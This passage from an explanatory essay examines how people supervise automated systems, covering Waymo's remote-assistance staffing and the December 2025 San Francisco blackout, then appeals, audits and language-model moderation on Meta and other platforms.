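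A good average safety record can also hide a specific weakness. By Koopman's rough estimate, Waymo's record of school bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, even though its cars crash much less overall. Driving near school buses accounts for too few of the miles in any crash statistic to change the average much.

The crash figures measure the combined performance of the cars and the people who help them, which matters most to passengers and pedestrians. They don't show how the cars would perform if help came late, or how often a car acts on a wrong answer. Companies could settle much of this dispute by publishing how many requests their cars make per thousand miles, how many answers change what a car does, how many answers are wrong, and how many of the wrong ones the software rejects. The last figure is the most important because every company relies on its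 software to reject wrong answers as a safeguard. Waymo says it logs every interaction between its assistants and its cars and audits them regularly, so it should already be able to estimate that figure.

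## How many systems one person can supervise

The number of cars one person can supervise also depends on how often the cars need an answer. The span of supervision is the number of systems or decisions that one supervisor covers, such as cars in a fleet or posts that a platform's software has removed. Companies want a wide span because it makes supervision cheap. But if the span is too wide, requests pile up, and an error can cause harm before anyone gets to it.

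### The fan-out estimate

Roboticists use a measure called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003, to estimate how many robots one person can supervise. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) defines it using two durations. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the person must then spend on it.

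fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a driverless bus can run for nine minutes without attention and then needs one minute of it. The fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. An employee who spends a minute on each of ten buses gets back to the first one nine minutes after leaving it, just as it needs attention again.

The estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the time the employee needs to switch between buses. In the field trials described earlier, remote operators took from about 29 to 162 seconds to grasp a situation, depending on how much information they received from the vehicle. Adding 29 seconds to each one-minute interaction reduces the fan-out from 10 to 7, and adding 162 seconds reduces it to about 3.

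Two buses can also need help at the same time. One then has to wait, and an employee with ten buses is already busy every minute, with no spare time to catch up. Fan-out is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a safe workload. It also leaves out unexpected failures, such as a coat caught in a bus door, which an employee busy with another bus can't notice.

### Experiments with one operator

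Most fan-outs that researchers have measured are small. In *Plan or not* (2014), people worked with a remote robot on a search-and-rescue task while solving puzzles on the side. The fan-out was 2.30 when the robot could plan and 1.66 when it couldn't. By the formula, the robot took up about 43% of a person's time in the first case and 60% in the second.

*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study by Olsen and Wood in which people assigned goals to simulated search robots. The benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood suspected that this number depends heavily on the task. In the paper's own crowdsourced experiments, which used large swarms of simple robots, some tasks showed no such limit.

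One person can handle far fewer vehicles when driving them remotely than when monitoring them, because nobody can steer two at once. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) examined a case with 0.6 remote drivers per vehicle, or about 1.7 vehicles per driver. Drivers could cover more than one vehicle each only because vehicles need no driver between trips.

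Remote assistance should let one person supervise more systems, but simultaneous requests are hard to handle there too. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people guide simulated cars through road works on a motorway. One to four cars needed help at once, and participants had two minutes to get them all through. They either drew a path with the mouse, clicked a series of points, or chose from paths the software suggested.

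With more cars, participants missed more requests and left stopped cars waiting longer. They rated their workload at 5.5 out of 20 with one car and 9.5 with four. Choosing a suggested path worked best, while drawing paths became much worse with four cars. The software could present seven requests at once, but the researchers stopped at four because pilot tests had shown that four was highly demanding.

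Trained staff would probably do better than these participants, who were between 18 and 28 and had never done such work. With four cars, each car could get only 30 seconds of undivided attention, so participants may have missed some requests because they ran out of time, not because they were confused. But the simulation had no signal delay and the sessions were far shorter than a shift, so the task may have been easier than real supervision.

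One participant wanted the screen to switch automatically to the most urgent car, which would help only if the software could judge urgency. Researchers are still working on better displays for large fleets. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on supervising drones, notes that switching attention between individual drones and the overall mission can raise an operator's workload and weaken their grasp of the situation.

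### Staffing a control room

A company with thousands of cars pools their requests and sends each one to whichever assistant is free, instead of giving each assistant a fixed set of cars. It can then use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to estimate how many assistants it needs.

The calculation starts with the average number of busy assistants, which is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. For illustration, suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. That makes 50 requests a minute at half a minute each, so 25 assistants are busy on average. (The request rate and answer time are invented, because Waymo does not publish them.)

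Twenty-five assistants would not be enough, because requests bunch up by chance and a centre with no spare capacity never clears the queue. Call centres calculate how many extra staff they need with the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability that a caller has to wait. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) applies the formula to remote operators. In this example, 38 assistants could answer about 99% of requests immediately. With 70, the chance that a car has to wait is far below one in a billion.

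Large centres need proportionally less spare capacity, because random peaks in requests from different cars partly cancel out. Ten times as many requests would need about 290 assistants, not 380. This is a good economic argument for remote assistance, but it assumes that the cars' requests are independent of one another.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) studies what happens when requests arrive in batches. In the proposed system, a car that is unsure what lies ahead reports its situation to a centre, which simulates many possible futures and gives each one to a different person. One car can therefore create hundreds of tasks at once.

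Daw and colleagues found that a remote support centre needs twice as many staff when batches of requests double in size, but less than twice as many when the number of batches doubles. A manager who treats batches as a higher rate of single requests will always hire too few people. They still concluded that remote support needs fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car, at least for fleets of 1,000 or more.

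In the simplest version of their model, a centre needs more staff when requests arrive in batches. If 25 assistants are busy on average and requests arrive singly, the number busy has a standard deviation of 5. If requests arrive 50 at a time, the average is still 25 but the standard deviation is about 25. A centre that staffs for three standard deviations above the average needs 40 assistants in the first case and about 100 in the second.

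Daw and colleagues mention that batches of requests can have other causes, such as cars travelling close together. But a power cut strains a control room more than a single batch does, because cars that get an answer soon reach another junction where the traffic lights are out and send another request.

### When a whole city asks at once

Suppose, again for illustration, that traffic lights fail across a city where 1,500 of the cars are driving. Each car now needs one minute of help from an assistant after every five minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, each would need help once every six minutes, which makes 250 requests a minute. Seventy assistants can handle only 70 requests a minute.

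The queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car can't send another request. Each car then gets an answer every 1,500 ÷ 70 = 21.4 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes, spends one getting its answer, and waits for the other 15.4. At any moment, about 350 cars are driving and 1,150 are stopped.

Calculating fan-out is a quicker way to see the same problem. Each assistant could cover 120 cars in normal operation but only six during the power cut, so 70 assistants could look after about 420 cars during the cut.

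| Change from the power-cut example | Average wait | Cars driving | Cars stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 minutes | 350 | 1,150 |
| 140 assistants, not 70 | 4.7 minutes | 700 | 800 |
| 750 cars, not 1,500 | 4.7 minutes | 350 | 400 |
| Cars ask after 50 minutes of driving, not five | Almost none | 1,470 | 30 |

Taking half the cars off the road does not reduce the number driving. Seventy assistants release 70 cars a minute, and each car drives for five minutes, so 350 cars are driving whether the fleet has 750 cars or 1,500. The extra cars only add to the obstruction. A company that sees such a queue forming should therefore shrink its fleet immediately, even before it knows how long the failure will last.

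Making the cars ask less often works better still. But it is safe only if the cars didn't need most of the answers.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go.

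Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that a car with such a request waits until somebody answers. The assistant was therefore in the loop for those crossings, and a backlog of requests left a line of cars stopped.

The first signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began to park the cars or call them back.

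SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops rather than cars. Waymo reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, or about two per car. After more than 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest, which fits SFCTA's count of at least 63 retrievals.

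The count of long stops includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings. The software handled most situations, but the remaining cases were still enough to block streets.

Some of those cases were serious. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, which can be fatal, and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the state regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances".

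The city also struggled to reach anyone at Waymo. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually got through by contacting executives.

Philip Koopman told Fortune that Waymo's trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having problems. The power-cut example supports him, because once assistants are overloaded, more cars only lengthen the queue.

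Waymo explained at a city hearing in March 2026 that its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations. It also said the power company's estimates for restoring service had been too optimistic. The protocol is a good reason for finishing trips that have already begun, but not for accepting new ones.

How a company handles its queue of requests can make matters worse. Smith suspects that robotaxi companies in general have poor systems for ranking and assigning requests when there are too many. He also noticed that some Waymo cars were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may clear a car that still can't move because another Waymo is in front of it.

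The blackout involved fewer cars than the worked example, and they probably sent requests less often, but it is unknown how closely the two cases matched. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or the ratio of remote operators to cars in operation.

### What changed afterwards

Waymo now has an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Such an alert could have helped on the afternoon of the blackout, as one could have at Knight Capital. Waymo also told the hearing that it had introduced a triage system for operational problems and given its hotline staff more training.

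The most important change is that Waymo can mark a region as having a blackout. Cars in a region-wide outage then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at traffic lights that have lost power, said Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This replaces hundreds of separate approvals with one decision about a whole area, which makes it a preset limit. Robotics researchers recommend something similar for swarms, since sending one command to many robots reduces the operator time each robot takes.

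Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was new. If assistants nearly always approved, dropping them reduces safety only slightly. But Waymo has not published how often an assistant told a car to stay where it was, so outsiders can't tell whether they did. A mistaken approval also affects only one car, while a mistake in marking the region would affect every car in it.

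Dozens of Waymo cars stalled together again in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, in the traffic after a fireworks show. KQED reports that more than 30 of them got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion. The cars that ran out of battery needed tow trucks, but none of these accounts mentions a backlog of remote requests.

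*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service on 18 November 2026 after several cars caused jams on flooded streets. The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before the pause, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. This was a better response than the one in December, and the worked example recommends it. It was also an easier case, because forecasters can predict a storm but not a substation fire.

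### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for its 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43. The website Human Progress took this as evidence that the cars are not remote-controlled, and Waymo's staff time per trip supports the same conclusion.

The ratio of cars to assistants is lower if it counts only cars on the road. Waymo's fleet drove about four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If a car averages 15 to 20 miles an hour while driving, roughly 1,200 to 1,600 cars are on the road at a typical moment, or 17 to 23 for each assistant. The number is higher at busy times, unless Waymo adds staff to match.

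The more serious limitation is that the ratio does not show how busy the assistants are. With one assistant for every 43 cars, most of the staff could be free, as in the example of normal running, or they could be barely keeping up. The two services would look the same on an ordinary day but perform very differently in a blackout. Telling them apart requires knowing how many requests come in and how long each takes to answer, figures that the companies withheld from Markey's office.

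The ratio has probably changed since February. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) gives a larger fleet for August. If there were still 70 assistants, there would be one for every 57 cars. Having more cars per assistant could mean that the cars need less help, that there is less spare capacity for emergencies, or both.

A regulator could require more staff. According to Human Progress, China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, though it has since relaxed the rule. In the power-cut example, that ratio would provide 500 assistants for 1,500 cars, twice as many as the cars would need. But on a normal day, only 12 or 13 of the 500 would be busy. Such a rule makes rare emergencies safer, but it is very expensive, and it leaves hundreds of people with almost nothing to do, which prepares them poorly for an emergency.

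### Failures that share a cause

Average workload is a poor guide to how a service will cope when its failures share a cause. Suppose the power cut in the example happens once a year and lasts an hour, during which the cars need 250 assistants. This raises the year's average number of busy assistants only from 25 to about 25.03, so a manager who plans from the average would not notice the difference.

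Goodall shows the same problem on a national scale. He assumes that automated cars do all the driving in the United States and that each needs five minutes of help for every 397 hours on the road. He bases this on how often Waymo's test cars needed a person to take over in 2018. About 19,000 remote operators, working in shifts, could support the whole country. But Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at once. If something stopped them all, there would be one operator for every eight cars, even if every operator in the country worked at the same time and helped only Boston.

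Cars in a fleet often need help for the same reason, because they run the same software, use the same maps and drive in the same weather. The Apollo Go stoppage in Wuhan was another case of many cars needing help at once.

An event that causes a surge in requests for help can also disrupt the people and equipment meant to respond. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo lost power at some of its own facilities, so it began returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. The surge in requests also delayed answers on the hotline for first responders, so the city could not promptly report blocked streets.

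Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, asked at the March hearing how Waymo could justify relying on staff in the Philippines during an emergency in San Francisco. Their distance is an advantage in one way, because a local power cut or earthquake won't affect them. His call for Waymo to be able to expand its workforce quickly in an emergency is more persuasive, but extra staff would need training in advance, and December's surge in requests lasted less than an hour before Waymo suspended the service.

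Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, wants regulators to make companies rehearse emergencies in simulations, according to Smart Cities Dive. A rehearsal could measure things the staffing ratio doesn't, such as how long cars wait when half a city's fleet requests help at once. It should include a failure of the mobile network. Smith points out that if wireless communications had gone down in the blackout, the cars could not have received any remote assistance. In that case, cars would have to get out of the way on their own, however many assistants were on duty.

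## How automated moderation acts first and is corrected later

Seventy assistants can look after 3,000 cars because most cars need no help most of the time. Online platforms have far more decisions to supervise. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), people produce hundreds of billions of posts, comments and other items on Facebook and Instagram every quarter, or more than two billion a day. Nobody could approve them all, so software decides what happens to nearly all of them and people correct a small share of its mistakes afterwards.

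Moderation should suit human-on-the-loop oversight better than driving does, because a platform can usually restore a post that it removed by mistake, although somebody has to find the mistake first.

### From upload to decision

When someone uploads a picture, the platform's software typically starts by comparing it with a database of material that people have already judged, such as known images of child abuse. An ordinary fingerprint of a file changes completely if a single pixel does, so platforms use "perceptual" fingerprints, which change only slightly when someone crops or compresses the picture. PDQ, a method that Facebook released in 2019, reduces a picture to 256 bits, and a common setting treats two pictures as the same if no more than 31 bits differ. The software then applies the original human judgment to every copy, even if that judgment was wrong.

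Matching can't recognise new material, so a model estimates how likely a new post is to break a particular rule. Older models learned to do this from labelled examples, while a large language model can also be given the written rule alongside the post. The platform sets thresholds for the estimate to determine what happens to each post.

Suppose a harmful post left up does $2 of damage, a wrongful removal does $18, and a moderator who always decides correctly costs $0.50 per post. If p is the probability that the post breaks the rule, the average costs are:

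- Leave it up: p × $2
- Remove it: (1 − p) × $18
- Ask a moderator: $0.50

Without moderators, the software should remove a post when p is above 90%, the point at which the first two costs are equal. With moderators, it should send the post to one of them when $0.50 is less than both other costs, which is when p is between 25% and about 97%. While the post waits for review, the software should hide it if p is above 90% and show it otherwise.

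| Probability that the post breaks the rule | What the software does | The moderator's position |
|---|---|---|
| Above 97% | Removes the post | On the loop, if they can restore it |
| 90–97% | Hides the post until a moderator decides | On the loop for hiding it, in the loop for removing it |
| 25–90% | Leaves the post up and queues it for a moderator | In the loop for removing it |
| Below 25% | Leaves the post up | On the loop, if they can find it and remove it |

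A moderator is in the loop when a flagged post stays up until they review it, and on the loop when the flag itself triggers removal. The same moderator may do both jobs in one shift, and a platform can switch between the two arrangements by changing a numerical setting.

The thresholds also depend on how much moderators cost. If a review costs $1 instead of $0.50, it is worthwhile only when p is between 50% and 94%. The software then removes posts it is less sure about and leaves up more posts that look suspicious. Above $1.80, asking a moderator is never worthwhile. Real platforms don't put a price on each post, and real moderators make mistakes, but a platform that cuts its moderation staff faces the same choice between paying for reviews and accepting more of the software's errors.

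EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* describes how Meta uses language models to take posts out of the review queue when it is sure they break no rule. This gives moderators more time for doubtful cases, but it also means a post can stay up without a person looking at it, even if users have reported it. Leaving some reports unread is a practice older than language models. In March 2020, Facebook warned that it was short of moderators and would not review some of the posts users flagged. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that, three years later, the company still wasn't fully reviewing every flagged post.

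It is hard to find out how often a person approves a removal before it takes effect. The EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, requires them to record each restriction they impose in a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci's *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) examines 630 million of these records, from eight platforms in the second half of 2025. TikTok made 91% of its recorded decisions fully automatically. X marked almost none of its decisions as automated but made nearly all of them on the day the content appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although their own transparency reports describe extensive automation. The database therefore can't show whether people approved these two platforms' decisions in advance (in the loop)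 or monitored them and could intervene (on the loop).

### Live video and voice

A harmful photograph can sometimes go unreviewed for an hour before many people see it. Viewers of a live stream see the harm as it happens, so there is almost no time to protect them. There is slightly more time to stop the video from spreading, but only until the first viewer saves a copy.

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook said that fewer than 200 people watched it live and that none of them reported it. The first report came 29 minutes after the stream began and 12 minutes after it ended. By the time Facebook removed the video, after a call from the police, people had viewed it about 4,000 times.

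In the next 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video. Matching mostly worked, blocking 1.2 million of them at upload, but some 300,000 got through. People had edited the video or filmed it off a screen, and Facebook eventually found more than 800 visibly different versions.

Facebook's software had not flagged the original stream. The company explained that it had few such videos to train a model on, and that a more sensitive model might flag thousands of streamed video games and make the real attack hard to find among the false alarms. It also rejected delaying every stream, as broadcasters sometimes do, because nobody could watch millions of streams a day during the delay, and users' reports would reach moderators later. This argument is sound as long as detection depends on users, but a delay would help if software could recognise an attack before the delay ended.

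The usual remedy is live escalation, in which software or a viewer flags a stream, the flag goes to the front of a queue, and a moderator with the authority to cut the stream reviews it immediately. This live supervision depends on the right flags reaching the front. In 2019, Facebook fast-tracked reports about streams that had just ended only if they concerned suicide. The first user report of the Christchurch stream was filed under a different reason, so it did not get fast review.

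Faster escalation helps only up to a point. When a gunman streamed his attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, on Twitch in May 2022, the site cut him off within two minutes of the first shots, but copies still drew millions of views elsewhere. Platforms therefore also limit in advance who may stream. Two months after the Christchurch attack, Facebook began suspending people from live streaming after a single serious violation of its rules.

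Speech is harder to moderate than video in some respects. In a game's voice chat, the target of an insult has heard it before any software can transcribe it, so a moderator can only mute the speaker to prevent the next one. Transcription also loses tone, which may be the only difference between a threat and a joke between friends. If the platform keeps no recording, nobody can check a complaint or an appeal. Microsoft's Xbox consoles partly solve this by letting a player save a sixty-second clip and send it with a complaint.

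Text can do harm just as quickly around a live event. During and after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, people posted racist comments about Black players on Instagram, where the players could read them that evening. The non-profit Vigilia Tech took hundreds of disputes about such comments to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions. According to its *Transparency Report*, the centre disagreed with Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed, but several of the posts were still up. The centre's decisions take 65 days on average.

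### Appeals

In an appeal, a user asks the platform to reverse a decision that has already taken effect. Baum and Laux's three modes leave out this kind of after-the-fact review, which also includes the bank clerk's decision to grant a credit card that software refused. The moderator who hears the appeal is on the loop for the removal, which happened without them, but in the loop for the restoration, because the post stays down until they decide. If software also decides the appeal, nobody is on the loop for that post. EU law forbids platforms from deciding these appeals by software alone.

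Appeals also differ from other supervision because the user has to notice the error and complain. Instagram reports a precision of 97% for its automated moderation in the EU, meaning that 97% of the removals are correct. At that rate, if software removed 1,000,000 posts, 30,000 of the removals would be wrong.

- The software wrongly removes 30,000 posts.
- If 2% of the people who posted them appeal, moderators see 600 of these errors.
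- The other 29,400 never surface.

People may not appeal because they expect to lose, can't find the form or no longer care about the post. Even a perfect appeals process would correct only one error in fifty here. Doubling the share of users who appeal would correct 600 more errors. Raising precision from 97% to 97.06% would prevent the same number.

The largest published set of results comes from the EU. *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (European Commission, 2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that the platforms had reversed 30% of them. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so the reversal rate is not the error rate for all decisions.

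The worked example can produce the same 30% reversal rate whether 3% or 10% of removals were wrong, so the reversal rate alone isn't enough to work out the error rate. Suppose that 1,400 of the 970,000 people whose posts the software rightly removed also appeal, and that moderators decide every appeal correctly. They receive 2,000 appeals and reverse 600. If 10% of removals had been wrong but only 0.6% of the wronged users had appealed, moderators would again have reversed 600 of about 2,000.

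The 30% reversal rate shows that appeals matter to the people who make them. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, and most of those would probably have stood if nobody had complained. The rate covers both human and automated decisions, so it can't be used to tell whether people or automated systems made more mistakes.

### When the platform does not send the evidence

EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body, such as Appeals Centre Europe. It covers six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and its staff check whether the platform followed its own rules. Its decisions are not binding.

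In the year to March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, found about 12,400 eligible and decided more than 10,200. In 72% of those decisions, the platform had not provided the disputed content, so the centre issued a "default decision" in the user's favour without examining the case.

| Type of dispute | Decided after seeing the content | Share in which the centre disagreed with the platform |
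|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left up a reported post | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The shortage of evidence is worst for suspended accounts. People sent in more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, and more than 5,000 fell within the centre's scope. The centre could fully review fewer than 150 of those, or less than 3%. Meta provided the content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes replied that they couldn't find the content, or sent only the user's profile description.

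These percentages are no better than the EU's figure for estimating how often platforms err, because users chose which cases to bring. The 35% for suspensions is especially weak because the platforms also influenced which cases the centre could examine. But the missing evidence is a serious failure, because a reviewer has to see what the decision was about, and the company whose decision is in dispute controls whether they can.

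Losing an account can cost someone their income. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays a New York Times investigation that began with the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. In another case, hackers seized the accounts of a group that celebrates Juneteenth, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. The group's founder made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

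More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. This is a reasonable defence of the newer tools, but it doesn't explain why the appeals failed. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. If so, either some of these reviewers saw too little to recognise the mistakes, or the cases never reached them.

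### Audits of samples

Audits can find errors that nobody appeals. A platform takes a random sample of removals and has its most careful reviewers decide each case again. In the worked example, a sample of 1,000 removals would contain about 30 errors, which would put the true error rate between roughly 2% and 4%. Checking the sample would take a thousandth of the work of checking every removal.

The audit restores only the posts in its sample, which leaves out nearly all of the 30,000 wronged users. It helps them only if the errors share a cause that the platform can trace. For example, a bug at Meta briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in the last quarter of 2025. Once a platform finds such a bug, it can restore all the affected posts at once, including those of people who never complained. A sudden rise in appeals may reveal the same problem sooner than a periodic audit.

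In late 2025, Meta began publishing global figures for precision, the share of its removals that were correct. For the third quarter, Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* gives a precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, with 36.5 million and 16.2 million wrongful removals respectively. Meta emphasises that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, but this figure divides the same mistakes by everything people posted, most of which nobody would have considered removing. Precision is more useful to someone whose post has just been removed, because it shows that the removal has roughly a one in ten chance of being wrong.

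Meta's EU precision figures for the second half of 2025 are higher, at 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram. They cover a different region and may cover different kinds of decision, so the two sets don't necessarily conflict. But Instagram's share of wrongful removals is 3% in the EU figures and up to 13% in the other set, so a single precision figure is a poor basis for comparing platforms.

Audit results also depend on the people who do the checking. On Instagram, the measured share of views that went to nudity and sexual content rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the increase to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples, so users may not have seen more of such content than before.

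Meta has begun to use AI for this measurement too. That could allow much larger samples, but an auditing model that resembles the moderating one may make the same mistakes. A platform could guard against this by having people recheck part of the AI's audit, especially in languages where the model has had little training.

### Harmful posts that stay up

Appeals against removals and audits of them cover only posts that the software took down, so they can't find the harmful posts it missed. Platforms need other ways to find those, such as user reports, outside groups that search for a particular kind of abuse, or random samples of everything people view.

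Random samples are the least biased of these and take the most work. On Facebook, violent and graphic content made up about 0.15% of views in late 2025. A random sample of 10,000 views would contain about 15 examples, and reviewers would need to check about 670,000 views to find 1,000. By contrast, a sample of 1,000 removals in the worked example contained 30 errors.

Trujillo and colleagues collected the precision and recall that platforms reported for their automated moderation in the EU. Precision is the share of removals that are correct, and recall is the share of violating posts that the system catches. Together, the two figures give the number of violating posts missed for every 1,000 removals. At Facebook's precision of 96%, 960 of every 1,000 removals are correct. If those 960 are 52% of all violating posts, there were about 1,846 violating posts (960 ÷ 0.52), and the software missed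 886 of them.

| Platform | Precision | Recall | Wrongful removals per 1,000 | Violating posts missed per 1,000 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | 40 | 886 |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% | 30 | 359 |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 24 | 65 |

On these figures, all three platforms miss violating posts more often than they wrongly remove harmless ones, and Facebook does so 22 times as often. Facebook nevertheless reports 100% accuracy, to the nearest hundredth of a percent. Almost all posts are harmless, and accuracy counts each one left alone as a correct decision, so a system that removed nothing would also look extremely accurate.

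TikTok has the best figures in the table, but it restricts so much content that even a small error rate affects many people. It reported removing or otherwise restricting content on its own initiative about 259 million times in the EU in the second half of 2025, while the EU database contains 169 million such actions. If 2.4% of them were wrong, TikTok made between four and six million mistakes in six months, depending on which count is used.

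The recall figures are less trustworthy than the precision figures, because a platform can calculate recall only if it knows how many violations it missed. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' posts and 99.96% for advertisements. Its software is unlikely to miss nearly every harmful video, so YouTube probably counts something different from what other platforms count.

Outside evidence is also a reason to be cautious about TikTok's 93.8% figure. When users disputed TikTok's decisions to leave up posts they had reported as hate speech, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with TikTok in 242 of 291 cases (83%), the highest rate among the four platforms it compared. Both figures could be correct, since people dispute the clearest failures. But if TikTok looks for missed posts mainly where its software already works well, its recall will seem higher than it is.

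Automated filters may miss the most in languages with fewer speakers. The Slovak association digiQ submitted disputes about posts attacking Roma, migrants, Jews and others, nearly all in Slovak. The centre disagreed with the platform in 84% of the digiQ cases it could review. According to its report, the posts had either escaped automated filters or not been assessed at all.

Finding the posts didn't get them removed. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from digiQ and two similar groups, but knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. These groups can notice and prove an error but have no power to correct it, so they are not on the loop in any useful sense.

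A platform can reduce wrongful removals by raising its thresholds, but this may leave more harmful posts up. In January 2025, Meta changed its policies to allow more speech and focus automated enforcement on severe violations. By August it reported, in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. That figure covers only over-enforcement and excludes harmful posts that Meta would have removed under its earlier approach, so it doesn't measure the full effect of the change.

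### Meta's move to language models

In 2026, Meta moved to automate the queue itself. It had already reported in May 2025 that language models performed better than people "for select policy areas", according to WYSU (2025), a US public radio station. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over several years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) confirms that the new systems are based on large language models.

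Meta reported that in early tests one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. The systems also work in languages that 98% of people online speak, whereas earlier ones covered about 80 languages. Meta promised to deploy each system only after it consistently outperformed existing methods, and to keep using people for the most consequential decisions.

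The change then happened faster than "several years" suggests. On 25 June 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the plans, that language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. Summaries of that story give different years for the replacement. *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, places it in 2026, while The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* places it in 2025. The 2026 date fits better with Meta's March announcement, although Meta's models were clearing some posts from the queue before then.

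Meta planned to expand its use of AI moderation by the end of 2026. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) reports that AI would handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain kinds of content, while the other two summaries put the figure above 90%. The Financial Times' sources expected savings of billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the reason and cited quality.

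Each time a language model takes over a review request, people move from being in the loop to being on the loop. A doubtful post used to wait for a moderator, but now a second model decides. A person becomes involved only if someone appeals, an audit happens to select the post, or a team notices a pattern. These checks therefore matter more, and they need enough staff.

Meta's main evidence is that in its tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. At that rate, if moderators would have made 30,000 mistakes, the models would make 26,100. That is 3,900 fewer mistakes, compared with the 600 that appeals corrected in the earlier example. When few people appeal, a modest improvement in the first decision can help more people than the whole appeals process. This is a strong argument for the change if the figures are right.

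However, a lower error rate and competent review of appeals benefit different people. Someone whose joke is removed may not care enough to appeal, but someone who loses a business will, and a slightly lower error rate doesn't help them if nobody competent reads the appeal. A single model's mistakes are also likely to be more alike than those of thousands of moderators. If it misclassifies a Turkish word, it may remove every post that uses the word in the same way, whereas moderators would probably disagree about some of them.

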